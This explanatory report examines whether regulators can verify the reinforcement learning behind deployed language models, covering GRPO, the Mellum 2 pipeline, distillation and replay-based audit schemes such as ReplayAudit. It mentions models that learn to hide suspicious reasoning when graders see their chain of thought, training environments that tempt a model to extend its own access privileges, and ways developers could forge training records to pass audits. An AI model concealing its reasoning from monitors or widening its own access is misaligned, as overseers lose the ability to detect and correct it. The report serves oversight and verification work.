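# Can regulators or auditors verify what reinforcement learning a deployed model received?

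## How reinforcement learning shapes a model, and what there is to verify

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it late in development to improve reasoning and coding and to make the models behave safely. They also make public statements about this training, for instance that a new model received extra safety training or that scores never depended on a particular factor. Outsiders mostly have to take these statements on trust, though some are much easier than others for a regulator, auditor or foreign government to check.

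Information about training matters even though anyone can test the finished model, partly because tests cover only the situations that the testers thought of. Interpreting the test results also depends on claims about training, a point that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, makes in a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. If the company had trained the model directly on one of its alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends), the model might have learned to do well on that test in a narrow way, and a good score would reveal little about its conduct elsewhere. Anyone who relies on the score therefore needs to know whether the company trained the model on that evaluation.

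A minor episode at OpenAI shows that a reward meant for one setting can change a model's behavior in others. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. By GPT-5.4, two thirds of the mentions came from users who had picked a "Nerdy" personality, although that setting accounted for only 2.5% of responses. OpenAI then compared rollouts (single attempts the model produced during reinforcement learning) with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the creature versions higher, which nobody had intended. Use of the creature words also grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers without the Nerdy setting, and many mentions of goblins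 appeared in the written examples that OpenAI used to train GPT-5.5.

OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the faulty reward, so the evidence that the reward caused the goblins is correlational, though the correlations fit that explanation well. Any user could see the goblins, but tracing them to a reward required the stored rollouts and their scores, which only OpenAI had.

Developers publish little about post-training by comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, mostly about tests, and its section on the training process has one sentence on post-training. The corresponding section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, has a paragraph on how reinforcement learning teaches the model to think before it answers, but does not list the stages, tasks or rewards.

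### The stages of post-training

Training starts with one very large run in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in general text. The resulting base model can continue a document but works poorly as an assistant. All later training is called post-training.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer takes prompts paired with finished answers and trains the model to make exactly those answers more probable. In preference training, which follows, people or other models judge which of two answers is better. The developer either trains a separate reward model to predict these judgements and uses its scores for reinforcement learning, or adjusts the language model on the pairs directly. The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result. Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement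 Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of asking a model for the sum of all primes below 20. The program extracts the final number from the model's answer and awards 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the model's function on known inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones.

The grader is the program, model or person that assigns a reward to a rollout. The environment is the set of tasks, tools and simulated surroundings in which the model makes its attempts.

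That order is traditional. Lambert notes that developers of reasoning models now arrange the same components differently, and that some replace the big reinforcement learning run with distillation, which means fine-tuning on the outputs of another model that has already had such a run. Developers may also branch a run and merge the results later. Safety training has no fixed place in the sequence. It can consist of example refusals in the fine-tuning data, a reward model that gives dangerous advice lower scores, or special environments. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added several environments after staff began using early versions of the model. These environments tempt the model to do things like extend its own access privileges, and penalise it when it does.

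In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset contains the text that the developer trained the model to produce. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) stress in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* that reinforcement learning has no such fixed target. The model writes the candidate answers itself, and training strengthens those that succeed. An auditor who had the complete list of prompts would therefore still not know what the model had learned to do with them. Reinforcement learning can also revisit the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, according to Lambert, while instruction tuning goes over its data once or twice.

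### One step of reinforcement learning

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) describes the procedure as a loop. The current model generates several responses to a prompt, and each response receives a number, called the reward. Training then changes the model's weights slightly so that the better-rewarded responses become more probable, and the loop repeats with the next prompt.

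How hard to push on each response is up to the algorithm. A common choice is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. If the rewards in the group are r, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

where sd is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. A positive advantage makes every token of that answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes every token less likely. The full method usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the model that the run started with.

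Suppose a model gives four answers to a prompt and the grader scores them 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives advantages of +1, −1, −1, +1. If a slightly more lenient grader also passes the third answer, the mean rises to 0.75, the standard deviation falls to about 0.43, and all four advantages change.

| Answer | Reward, strict grader | Advantage | Reward, lenient grader | Advantage |
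|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.73 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.58 |

The prompt, the answers and the training code are identical in both cases, but changing the grader trains the model to repeat the third answer instead of avoiding it. It also pushes the model much more strongly away from the second answer. If the third answer politely evaded a safety rule, for example, the new grader would encourage evasion that the original one discouraged.

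Dividing by the standard deviation makes advantages larger when nearly all the answers pass or nearly all fail, as the algorithms chapter of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If one of eight answers fails, its advantage is about −2.65. A single wrong verdict on an otherwise easy prompt can therefore weigh more than one on a prompt where half the answers pass.

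If every answer to a prompt gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the rewards do not change the model. Liu and colleagues describe a variant of GRPO that discards such prompts for this reason. A developer could therefore run thousands of safety prompts through the training loop on a model that already handled them all acceptably, and truthfully report a safety stage that had almost no effect.

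The effect of reinforcement learning depends on the starting checkpoint (the saved copy of the weights from which a training stage begins) and the prompts, as well as the grader. Clay and colleagues tried to teach models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding only the complete phrase. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned it after some 40 steps without progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did, because it almost never produced the phrase and so there was nothing to reinforce. With partial credit for near misses, models could learn even behaviour that they had practically never shown before. In another experiment the rewards were random numbers, and their effect depended on the prompts. On a narrow set of mathematics problems, random rewards could reinforce answers that the model already tended to get right, while on a broad mix they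 eroded its abilities. These are toy tasks, and the percentages should not be read as thresholds for a commercial model. But the results suggest that "we rewarded safe behaviour" is an incomplete description of a training stage without the starting checkpoint, the prompts and the exact reward.

### Presence, absence and identity

The statements that developers make about training are of different kinds, and evidence that settles one may be useless for another.

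A presence claim states that a stage of training took place as described. Developers make many of these claims. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra mentions "new robustness safety training techniques" and improvements that extend to "grading during reinforcement learning". The system card is a bit more specific about minors. It states that OpenAI built new safety training for users under 18 into post-training, covering areas such as self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content. The model scored better than its predecessor in all six categories of OpenAI's under-18 tests, as one would expect if this training took place. But a better base model or other safety data might have produced the same gain, and OpenAI ran the tests with its protections for minors in place, so the scores may not isolate the effect of the training.

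An absence claim states that something did not happen, for example that no reward was ever computed from the model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning text it writes before its answer. Developers check this text for signs of misbehaviour. If graders punish suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out of the text while acting as before.

Anthropic reported that it does not train against chains of thought, with two exceptions. Filters with access to this reasoning text screened some of the fine-tuning data, and a technical error exposed the text to the reward code in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The same error affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much this changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

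Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that someone who read 100 random grader inputs, and knew what to look for, would probably have caught the fault. A check of that size would almost certainly have missed an earlier, separate error in Opus 4.6, also described in the post, which affected fewer than 0.01% of samples. A better test, which Redwood also suggests, is to edit only the chain of thought in a stored rollout and see whether the reward changes.

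In the same post, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' chains of thought away from the graders, but this turned out to be wrong. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI built a system to scan its past training and found that graders had seen the chains of thought of several models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the rollouts in the relevant part of training. Neither company seems to have lied, but an outsider who trusted both could still have held a false belief, which is a reason to want verification even from honest developers.

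An identity claim states that the model being served is the one whose training was examined. Without it, even the best evidence about a safety stage may concern weights that no customer uses. Anthropic says it takes "snapshots" of a model at various points in training and also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards; unless the card notes otherwise, its results come from the final snapshots. Comparing two models' answers does not establish whether they had the same training. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards around them, so one may answer a question about a pathogen that is blocked on the other. Two models with different training can also agree on every question that a tester happens to ask.

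### The tools in brief

Most technical proposals for checking such claims start from a training record, which is the saved data, code, settings, random seeds and checkpoints that someone could use to repeat a run.

A commitment is a published hash of a record, a short string computed from the file that doesn't reveal its contents. If the developer later changes even one reward from 0 to 1, the record no longer matches the hash. But an auditor can't tell from the hash whether the original record was true.

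Replay means rerunning part of a recorded computation to check whether it gives the recorded result. In the version *OVIG* (2026) describes, the checkers load a committed starting state, rerun the declared updates with the same data, random seeds and settings, and compare the final weights. Honest reruns can differ slightly because different chips add rounded numbers in different orders, so the checkers have to tolerate some mismatch.

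Attestation is a statement signed by hardware about which code and data it loaded. It typically relies on a secure enclave, an area of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The auditor has to trust the chip and its manufacturer instead of the developer's word about the software.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker confirm that a computation was correct without seeing its private inputs. A developer could in principle use one to prove that an update followed from committed data without showing the data or the weights. The proof covers only the steps that its designers encoded, as *ReplayAudit* (2026) notes in a comparison of such methods.

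In the GRPO example, a commitment would fix the rewards 1, 0, 1, 1, and a replay would confirm that they lead to +0.58, −1.73, +0.58, +0.58 and then to the recorded weights. If the record includes an automatic grader, the checkers can rerun that too. None of these checks shows whether the third answer deserved to pass. There is also a more basic gap, which *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes for its own system. An intact chain of hashes and an exact replay show that nobody altered the record afterwards and that it can be regenerated, but they do not show that the claimed training procedure produced it. This gap weakens absence claims most, because a flawless record of one run is no evidence about a run that the developer left out.

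### A cooperative company or a rival state

How much these gaps matter depends on who is checking whom. In the milder case, the company mostly cooperates with the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) addresses this case. It proposes third-party audits of the leading developers, with deep access to their information and graded "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit supports. The auditor can interview engineers, request logs and ask follow-up questions. The likely problems are mistakes, gaps in the records and the company's tendency to present favourable evidence.

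How convincing a company's account is depends a good deal on what the reader assumes about the details it leaves out. Redwood Research found OpenAI's conclusion that the grading error did little harm very reasonable if every missing detail favours the company, but found the account not at all persuasive if OpenAI selected the evidence to reassure its readers. One of the missing details was the amount of reinforcement learning, which OpenAI treats as a commercial secret. Without it, outsiders cannot work out how strongly a faint signal in the rewards might have shaped the model.

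Verification is harder under a treaty between states than at a cooperative company, which can often satisfy an auditor by opening its files. A state that suspects its rival has to look for computation that was never recorded in those files. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes opponents who might spend billions of dollars to get around the checks. Such a government could prepare a false training record in advance, with matching hashes, or do the forbidden training on undeclared chips. It would also have reason to fear that inspectors might steal its model weights or methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore combines more than 20 mechanisms into six layers. Some of them, such as sensors that account for the work done by AI chips, do not start from the developer's own records.

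## A published training pipeline: Mellum 2

JetBrains, which makes software for programmers, released the coding model Mellum 2 in May 2026. Anyone can download the model, which is small by current standards, with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights). *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's post-training in far more detail than leading developers' system cards do. An auditor of a commercial model would have to establish at least as much about its post-training, usually with less help from the developer.

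### Two models from one base

JetBrains first trained a base model on text and code, then extended the length of text it can handle. It then used supervised fine-tuning to turn one copy of the base into Instruct, an assistant that answers directly, and another into Thinking, which writes out a chain of thought first. Each then had its own reinforcement learning run, and the two runs "never share weights". JetBrains published the two final models and the four checkpoints that lead up to them.

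Both fine-tuning runs used the same data but treated it differently. For Instruct, JetBrains removed the reasoning text and trained on every assistant turn in a conversation. For Thinking, it left out conversations without reasoning, trained only on the last turn, and expanded longer conversations into up to five examples each. The Thinking run used about 167 billion tokens and the Instruct run about 47 billion, so an auditor who knew only that they shared a dataset would know fairly little about how each model was trained.

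The data included refusals, other safe responses, and examples in which the model introduces itself as Mellum 2. A model's own account of its origins is poor evidence. In early runs without the introductions, the model consistently said that Google had developed it, although JetBrains had used no Google models to generate training data.

For reinforcement learning, JetBrains assembled two sets of about 260,000 prompts each, covering code, mathematics, tool use, instruction following, reasoning and general knowledge. The sets mostly overlap, but the Thinking set has harder mathematics. Neither model can have trained on its whole set. Each step used 256 prompts and the Thinking run lasted 100 steps, so it trained on at most 25,600 prompts, about a tenth of its set. The Instruct run lasted 500 steps, so it trained on at most about half of its set. JetBrains' *Public Summary of Training Content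 for General-Purpose AI Models* (2026) gives the size of each set and the number of steps, but not the number of prompts per step, so readers cannot calculate these limits from the summary alone.

None of the six domains covers safety. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, the Instruct model gave harmful answers 8.4% of the time before reinforcement learning and 23.1% afterwards. The rate for Thinking rose from 12.2% to 20.6%. Kojic and colleagues attribute the change to a known tendency of such training to relax refusals. They report no run with safety prompts added, so it is unclear how much the missing domain matters. But the checkpoints before and after are both public, and only the reinforcement learning run lies between them, so anyone can repeat the comparison and attribute the change to that run. An auditor who verified only the safety fine-tuning would have confirmed a true presence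 claim about a model noticeably safer than the one people use.

### The graders

A gateway program sends each Mellum 2 rollout to a suitable grader on a separate cluster of machines. Code and mathematics get the usual automatic checks. In a simulated office, with tasks such as managing calendars and email, the grader replays the model's actions and compares the outcome with the intended one. Kojic and colleagues write that a program can unambiguously check the response to every prompt, but their list of graders also includes an unnamed language model that grades free-form answers.

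A response that the grader cannot score gets zero reward, but if the grader is temporarily down, the system tries again. An auditor would want to see this distinction in the logs, because a bug that scored outages as zero would train the model away from good answers.

JetBrains also changed the reward after the model in an early Instruct run began to think aloud in its answers, with a lot of "wait" and "let me check". In the production run, JetBrains reduced the reward for correct answers that contained many such words. Near the end of training, the average mathematics answer had 0.6 of them, compared with 7.3 in the run without the penalty. The penalty is reasonable for a product that should give brief answers, but a developer that had promised never to train against a model's reasoning would have to explain whether a similar penalty broke that promise.

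### Merging and distilling specialists

Mellum 2's two branches remain separate, unlike those in many larger pipelines, which are later combined. Reinforcement learning on several domains at once can give weak signals and make the domains interfere with each other, according to *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026), so developers of frontier models often train specialist models and then combine them.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a pair of models of which the larger has 1.6 trillion parameters, describes this on a grand scale. DeepSeek fine-tuned each specialist and gave it a separate reinforcement learning run with prompts and rewards for its domain. More than ten specialists then served as teachers for a single student, in a process called on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, a teacher computes how likely it would have been to choose each possible token at each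 point, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Training reduces the quantity

L = Σ w_i · D_KL(student ‖ teacher_i)

where w_i is the weight of teacher i and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Suppose the student is equally likely to begin a refusal or an answer, while the teacher would refuse with a probability of 90%. The divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, and it falls to zero as the student approaches 90%. There is no reward in this calculation. The rewards shaped the teacher, and they influence the student only through the teacher's probabilities.

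DeepSeek replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its previous pipeline with distillation. Much of the reinforcement learning behind the released model therefore took place in its teacher models, and an auditor would need a training record for each one. The auditor would also need the teachers' weights, because DeepSeek found the full tables of teacher probabilities too large to store, even on disk, and its system reconstructs them during training from smaller intermediate values.

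This matters for claims about safety training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training an "alignment expert" and an "agentic expert" separately, then distilling both into one model. Proof that the alignment expert was trained exactly as described would not show how much of its behaviour the final model picked up. Microsoft put safety training at the end for MAI-Thinking-1, according to *ACLArena* (2026). It fine-tuned the model on filtered rollouts from several specialists, then ran a light reinforcement learning stage aimed partly at safety and at fewer needless refusals. Evidence about that last stage would apply directly to the final model.

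Merging combines models' weights directly, in the simplest case by averaging them. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a more elaborate method, which fuses two reinforcement learning specialists by solving a system of linear equations for each layer. Anyone who has both parent models and the recipe can easily check the merge by repeating the arithmetic. The recipe has to include the number format, because reinforcement learning changes weights so little that 16-bit rounding distorts the result. But the merged model has two training histories, one from each parent, and no training log of its own, because merging involves no training. Distillation is harder to trace than merging, because no simple formula leads from the teachers' weights to the student's.

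### The record of one training step

To follow a single update from start to finish, an auditor would need everything in this table.

| Part of the record | Contents for one step of Mellum 2 |
|---|---|
| Policy checkpoint | The weights and optimizer state before the update, and any older weights that wrote some of the rollouts |
| Prompts and selection rule | The 256 prompts used, the extra ones sampled, and the rule for dropping prompts |
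| Rollouts | 4,096 attempts, including tool results and the probability of each token when the model wrote it |
| Random seeds | The seeds for picking prompts and sampling tokens, and the order in which rollouts reached the trainer |
| Grader version | Test code, reference answers, the judge model and its instructions, and penalty settings |
| Rewards | Raw scores, penalties, errors and retries |
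| Update | The training code, its settings and the resulting weights |

Developers seldom describe what they keep, but intermediate checkpoints are probably what they most often fail to save. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran the post-training of OLMo 2, a small open model, and saved a checkpoint every 200 steps during reinforcement learning. Saving at that interval would have produced no intermediate checkpoints for Mellum 2's Thinking run.

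The reason is mostly size. Mellum 2's weights take up about 24 GB in a 16-bit format, and the running averages that its optimizer keeps would add some 96 GB at 32-bit precision. Saving both after each of the 600 steps in the two runs would take around 72 TB. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has more than 100 times as many parameters. Rollouts take up far less space. Even if every rollout in both Mellum 2 runs had reached the maximum length, their text would fit into roughly 200 GB at four bytes per token.

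Some developers keep rollouts. OpenAI had enough of its past training data to search for grading errors, and *Replay, Don't Resample* proposes using logged rollouts from specialists to train a combined model. Other training data is more easily lost. JetBrains generated about 1.5 times as many rollouts as it needed and discarded every group in which all the rewards were equal. Without the discarded groups, an auditor can't tell whether those prompts were too easy or too hard for the model, or whether the grader was broken. Token probabilities and the order in which rollouts arrived are also easily lost, because the developer has little use for them after the update. DeepSeek's training system frees bulky per-token data from memory as soon as it has been used.

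More complete records are feasible, though. DeepSeek's report describes one log that saves each token as the model generates it, and another that records every command run in the simulated computers where the model practises, along with the result. DeepSeek also made its calculations reproducible to the last bit. It did this largely to debug training and recover from interruptions. For an audit, the developer would have to keep the logs after training ends.

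### Five difficulties for an auditor

An auditor has to know which checkpoints led to the deployed model, and model names are little help. Mellum 2 Instruct starts from the base model, while the Instruct version of Olmo 3, an open model family, starts from a checkpoint that had already learned to write chains of thought, as *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) explains. A lineage can also span several companies. The coding company Cognition made SWE-2.1 by running reinforcement learning on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, according to its *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026). Cognition can show an auditor its own records but probably not those of Kimi's developer. Developers also keep extending lineages. By October, JetBrains had released Mellum2.1, a successor with further reinforcement learning, according to its *Mellum2.1 Gets to Work* (2026).

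The two Mellum 2 RL runs trained on up to 2.5 million rollouts, all generated during training. JetBrains' public summary describes them in one sentence: "RL also uses model rollouts scored by verifiers." A developer can publish a hash of its prompts before training, but it can hash the rollouts only as the model produces them.

In DeepSeek-V4's training, the model being trained also grades answers to tasks that are hard to check by program, and reinforcement learning improves its grading at the same time, so the grader can change with every update. Other graders and tasks come from outside the developer. JetBrains took mathematics problems from the data released with *Olmo 3* (2025) and many other tasks from the chipmaker Nvidia. Developers can easily keep fixed copies of such data. But if a developer uses another company's online model as a judge, that company may alter or retire it, and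 nobody can then repeat the grading.

**Stale rollouts.** To keep its chips busy, JetBrains generated rollouts and updated the model on separate machines at the same time. A rollout could be up to two steps older than the model it helped to train, and a single rollout could span two versions of the weights. Even identical weights gave different results on the two sets of machines. Mellum 2 sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and tiny numerical differences could change which sub-networks it used. JetBrains ignored tokens whose probability on the training machines was less than half, or more than five times, what it had been at generation. An accurate record will therefore contain text that the listed checkpoint would not reproduce exactly. If a checker allows for these mismatches, a dishonest developer could get some false records past the check.

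**Small unrecorded runs.** *Mellum2-12B-SFT-DPO-Experiment* describes how an outsider further trained Mellum 2 Thinking on 3,000 examples and 2,439 preference pairs, using four GPUs. JetBrains had used 128 newer GPUs for its fine-tuning. The outsider's run lowered the model's score on a coding test from 0.30 to 0.19. This damaged the model rather than giving it a hidden skill, but it shows that a small amount of computation can noticeably change a model.

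Automated research may make such runs much more common. *Athanor* (2026) describes AI agents that run post-training experiments on their own. One agent averaged two reinforcement learning models that other agents had trained. Later, a second agent kept the shortest correct answers its model had given, 4,840 in all, and trained the model on them. The same day, another agent copied the second agent's programs and used the answers to fine-tune a merged model that yet another agent had made. If the record omitted one of these steps, the remaining logs could all be accurate and still give the wrong ancestry for the final model.

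## Training records checked by replay, from proof-of-learning to ReplayAudit

Repeating a whole training run would cost an auditor about as much as it cost the developer, so most replay schemes rely on spot checks. The developer saves a training record that includes checkpoints, and the auditor reruns a few segments of the training. Nearly all the experiments with this method used training on fixed data, so applying their results to reinforcement learning takes some extrapolation.

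### Proof-of-learning and its successors

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way for the owner of a stolen model to prove that they trained it. During training, the owner saves the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the settings and a list of the examples used in each step. A verifier loads one saved copy, repeats the updates up to the next one, and checks that the result is close to that next copy, allowing for rounding differences between chips. To save work, the verifier repeats only the stretches in which the weights changed most, where a forger's shortcuts should be easiest to spot.

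The verifier also has to know where the training started. If the developer says it started from random weights, a statistical test can check whether they look random. If it started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof, and so does any model it came from. Jia and colleagues call this a chain of trust. Post-training always starts from an existing model, so the chain can get long, and numerical noise might make an honest record fail at any link. If an honest record passes each link 99% of the time, a chain of ten links passes about 90% of the time.

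The forger in this scenario never trained the model and wants to fake the proof for less than the cost of training. A regulator may face a developer who did train the model, has all the original files, and would spend more than the run cost on a convincing false record. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a scheme designed for governments facing such a developer. At random moments, each AI chip saves a hash of the part of the model's weights in its memory. Inspectors later collect the hashes from a random sample of chips, and for each one the developer has to produce a training record that leads to those weights. The inspectors replay parts of the record on a "trusted cluster", a group of machines that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so the data and weights stay secret.

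This scheme could reveal a run that the developer never declared, because the hashes come from the chips rather than the developer's files. But it works best for huge runs. Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors would have to examine at a company with 100,000 chips, each saving a hash about every ten days. For a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations within a month, they would have to examine 771 chips a year. For a run the size of GPT-3's, which used about 3 × 10^23 operations, the number rises to 24,300. Many post-training stages are smaller still, and Shavit does not try to cover the fine-tuning of existing models.

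Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for tests of the training record that take less compute. The trainer hands over the training data in order, the code and settings, and the saved checkpoints. A language model does unusually well, for a while, on text it has just trained on, so the record is suspect if a checkpoint shows no such effect for the examples listed right before it. The trainer also derives the random seed from a hash of the dataset, so changing even one example produces different starting weights and a different order of examples. This makes it very hard to invent a false dataset that fits the real checkpoints. The auditor then retrains only the stretches that look suspicious.

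On a small GPT-2 model, running these tests on 1% of the examples took 1.3% as much computation as the original run, not counting any retraining. But the tests could miss a modest amount of undeclared data in a few stretches of training, which may be enough to plant a backdoor. Researchers have also shown that forged records could pass some of the early schemes, as Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues note in *Verde* (2025).

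### How ReplayAudit works

*ReplayAudit* is a more recent system for clients who pay an outside company to fine-tune a model and want to check that the company did the work as agreed. An auditor of an AI developer would be in a similar position, except that ReplayAudit's client supplies the dataset and settings itself. The experiments used LoRA, which uses less compute than full fine-tuning because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them.

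Before training, the two sides commit to the base model, the settings and the dataset. During training, the provider writes a record of each step. The record contains hashes of the batch of examples and of the training state before and after the step, the reported loss (how badly the model did on the batch), and the size of the weight update. It also contains the hash of the previous record, so nobody can replace a record later without changing all those that follow. Every few steps, the provider saves a full checkpoint.

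When training ends, the provider seals the record by handing over a hash that covers all of it. The auditor picks random steps to check only after that, because a provider who knew the selection in advance could do those steps properly and cheat on the rest. In the full design, the random numbers come from a public source that neither side controls, but in the prototype the auditing software generated them locally.

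For each step drawn, the provider reveals the nearest earlier checkpoint and the batches that followed. The auditor confirms that they match the sealed hashes, reruns the steps, and checks that the result matches the record bit for bit. Earlier schemes accepted small differences, so a dishonest provider could hide small changes to the model and accumulate them over many steps.

An exact rerun needs more than the model's weights. The usual optimizers keep running averages of past gradients (the directions in which earlier batches pushed each weight) and use them in every update. If the average for one weight is 1 and the next gradient is 0, then with a common setting the new average is 0.9 and the weight keeps moving. An auditor who restored only the weights would start the average at 0 and compute no movement. A checkpoint must therefore include the optimizer's averages and step counts, the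 position in the learning-rate schedule and in the dataset, and the state of the random number generators. An honest record can fail the check if any of these is missing.

In the main trial, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters for 100 steps, saving a checkpoint every five steps. They planted a false loss report at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The auditor drew ten steps at random and accepted the first seven. The eighth was step 35, where the recorded update size was zero but the rerun produced about 0.085, so the auditor rejected the record. Separate checks aimed at steps 19 and 51 caught the other two, and a check of an honest step passed.

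The draw had not included step 19, so the false loss report would have gone unnoticed without the other falsehoods. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training, which is a lot for a spot check. Much of this is due to the trial's small scale. The auditor had to rerun 34 steps to check eight, and in a long run, a third of the steps would be an unusually large sample.

The auditor in this system sees the model, checkpoints and batches, which a developer may not want to disclose. Zero-knowledge systems such as VeriLoRA avoid that disclosure, while AFTUNE relies on secure hardware for part of the checking.

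### The odds of catching a bad step

If a record of N steps contains k bad ones and the auditor checks s steps at random, the chance of picking at least one bad step is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s steps out of n. The fraction is the chance that all the chosen steps are good. With 10 checks in a record of 200 steps, the auditor picks a bad step 5% of the time if there is one, 23% if there are five, and 41% if there are ten.

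The real odds are somewhat better, because the auditor starts from a checkpoint and reruns every step up to the chosen one. With a checkpoint every five steps, *ReplayAudit* calculates that ten random checks would have a 55% chance of covering at least one of five skipped updates, instead of 23%. More frequent checkpoints reduce the computation needed for each check, but they also reduce this improvement in the odds.

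Replaying the steps after a bad one doesn't reveal the error. If a provider uses the wrong learning rate at step 50, all the later weights differ from what they should have been, but step 51 is still a correct update of the weights it started from. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, a wrong reward at one step can change everything the model does afterwards, but every later step will replay perfectly.

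To improve the odds of picking a bad step, *ReplayAudit* ranks the steps by how unusual their reported loss changes and update sizes are, then uses about 80% of its checks on the most unusual 15%. This worked well when the provider had secretly multiplied the learning rate by four. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model with five bad steps, 12 checks gave the same 90% chance of picking one as 37 random checks, and the median audit time fell by 49%. With ten bad steps, 6 checks replaced 20 and the audit took 67% less time.

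Skipped updates looked less unusual. In the 1.5-billion-parameter test, none of the five skipped updates ranked in the top 15%, so the auditor needed 46 checks instead of 37, and the audit took 38% longer than one with random sampling. The researchers also chose the number of checks knowing where the bad steps were, which a real auditor wouldn't know. The provider writes the reports that determine the ranking, and when the researchers replaced the suspicious values with smooth ones in another test, the ranking again did worse than chance. Random sampling seems safer against a provider who might cheat deliberately, because its odds of catching bad steps don't depend on what the provider reports.

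### Repeating a calculation exactly

AI chips split long sums among thousands of parallel units and add the parts in whichever order is fastest, which changes the rounding. Deterministic training fixes the order but is usually slower.

In *ReplayAudit*, the full recording set-up slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 13% with texts of 512 tokens and by 50% with texts of 2,048 tokens. Nearly all of the slowdown came from deterministic calculation, while hashing and saving the records added less than one percentage point. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models often involves much longer texts, so the slowdown could be worse, although better software might reduce it.

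In return, replay matched the original training to the last bit in all 2,100 steps the researchers reran, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Where they compared the deterministic models with normally trained ones, accuracy was practically the same. However, the auditor needed the same type of chip and the same software as the provider, which a regulator might not have, especially if the provider designs its own chips.

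In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction. Their company, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters so that anyone can rerun a training step on an Nvidia chip, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and get exactly the same result. They had to fix the order of every sum, as well as details that differ between chips, such as how to treat numbers very close to zero. The order of the training data doesn't depend on how many chips are in use, so one machine can repeat the whole cluster's work a piece at a time.

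The run took 80,957 steps on 48 H100 chips over about a month. Gensyn hashed the training state after every step and released a checkpoint every 100 steps, along with all the data and the training code. This is probably the most complete public training record of any language model, but it covers only the initial training on general text, not reinforcement learning.

Training that could be repeated exactly on any hardware ran about five times slower than training with well-optimized standard software, not counting the hashes. Those added about six seconds to steps that typically took 28. Gensyn also used 8-bit arithmetic to limit the slowdown, and the resulting model predicted text less well than a version trained with normal precision. A frontier developer would be unlikely to accept these drawbacks for a large run, but might for a short safety stage.

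One person could not check the whole record either. The training used 48 chips for almost 28 days, so repeating it on a single H100 would take more than three and a half years. Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check a few steps each. That might work for a public model, but a commercial developer would have to find auditors it trusted with its weights, and there would be far fewer of those than volunteers for a public model.

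Arun and colleagues, also mostly at Gensyn, designed Verde to settle disagreements about a calculation. A client gives the same job to two or more companies. If their results differ, a referee compares the hashes of their checkpoints to find the first step at which they diverged, then finds the first operation that differs within that step, and recalculates only that operation. The referee needs very little computing power, and an honest company always wins the dispute. But at least one of the companies has to be honest, and the client pays for the whole job at least twice.

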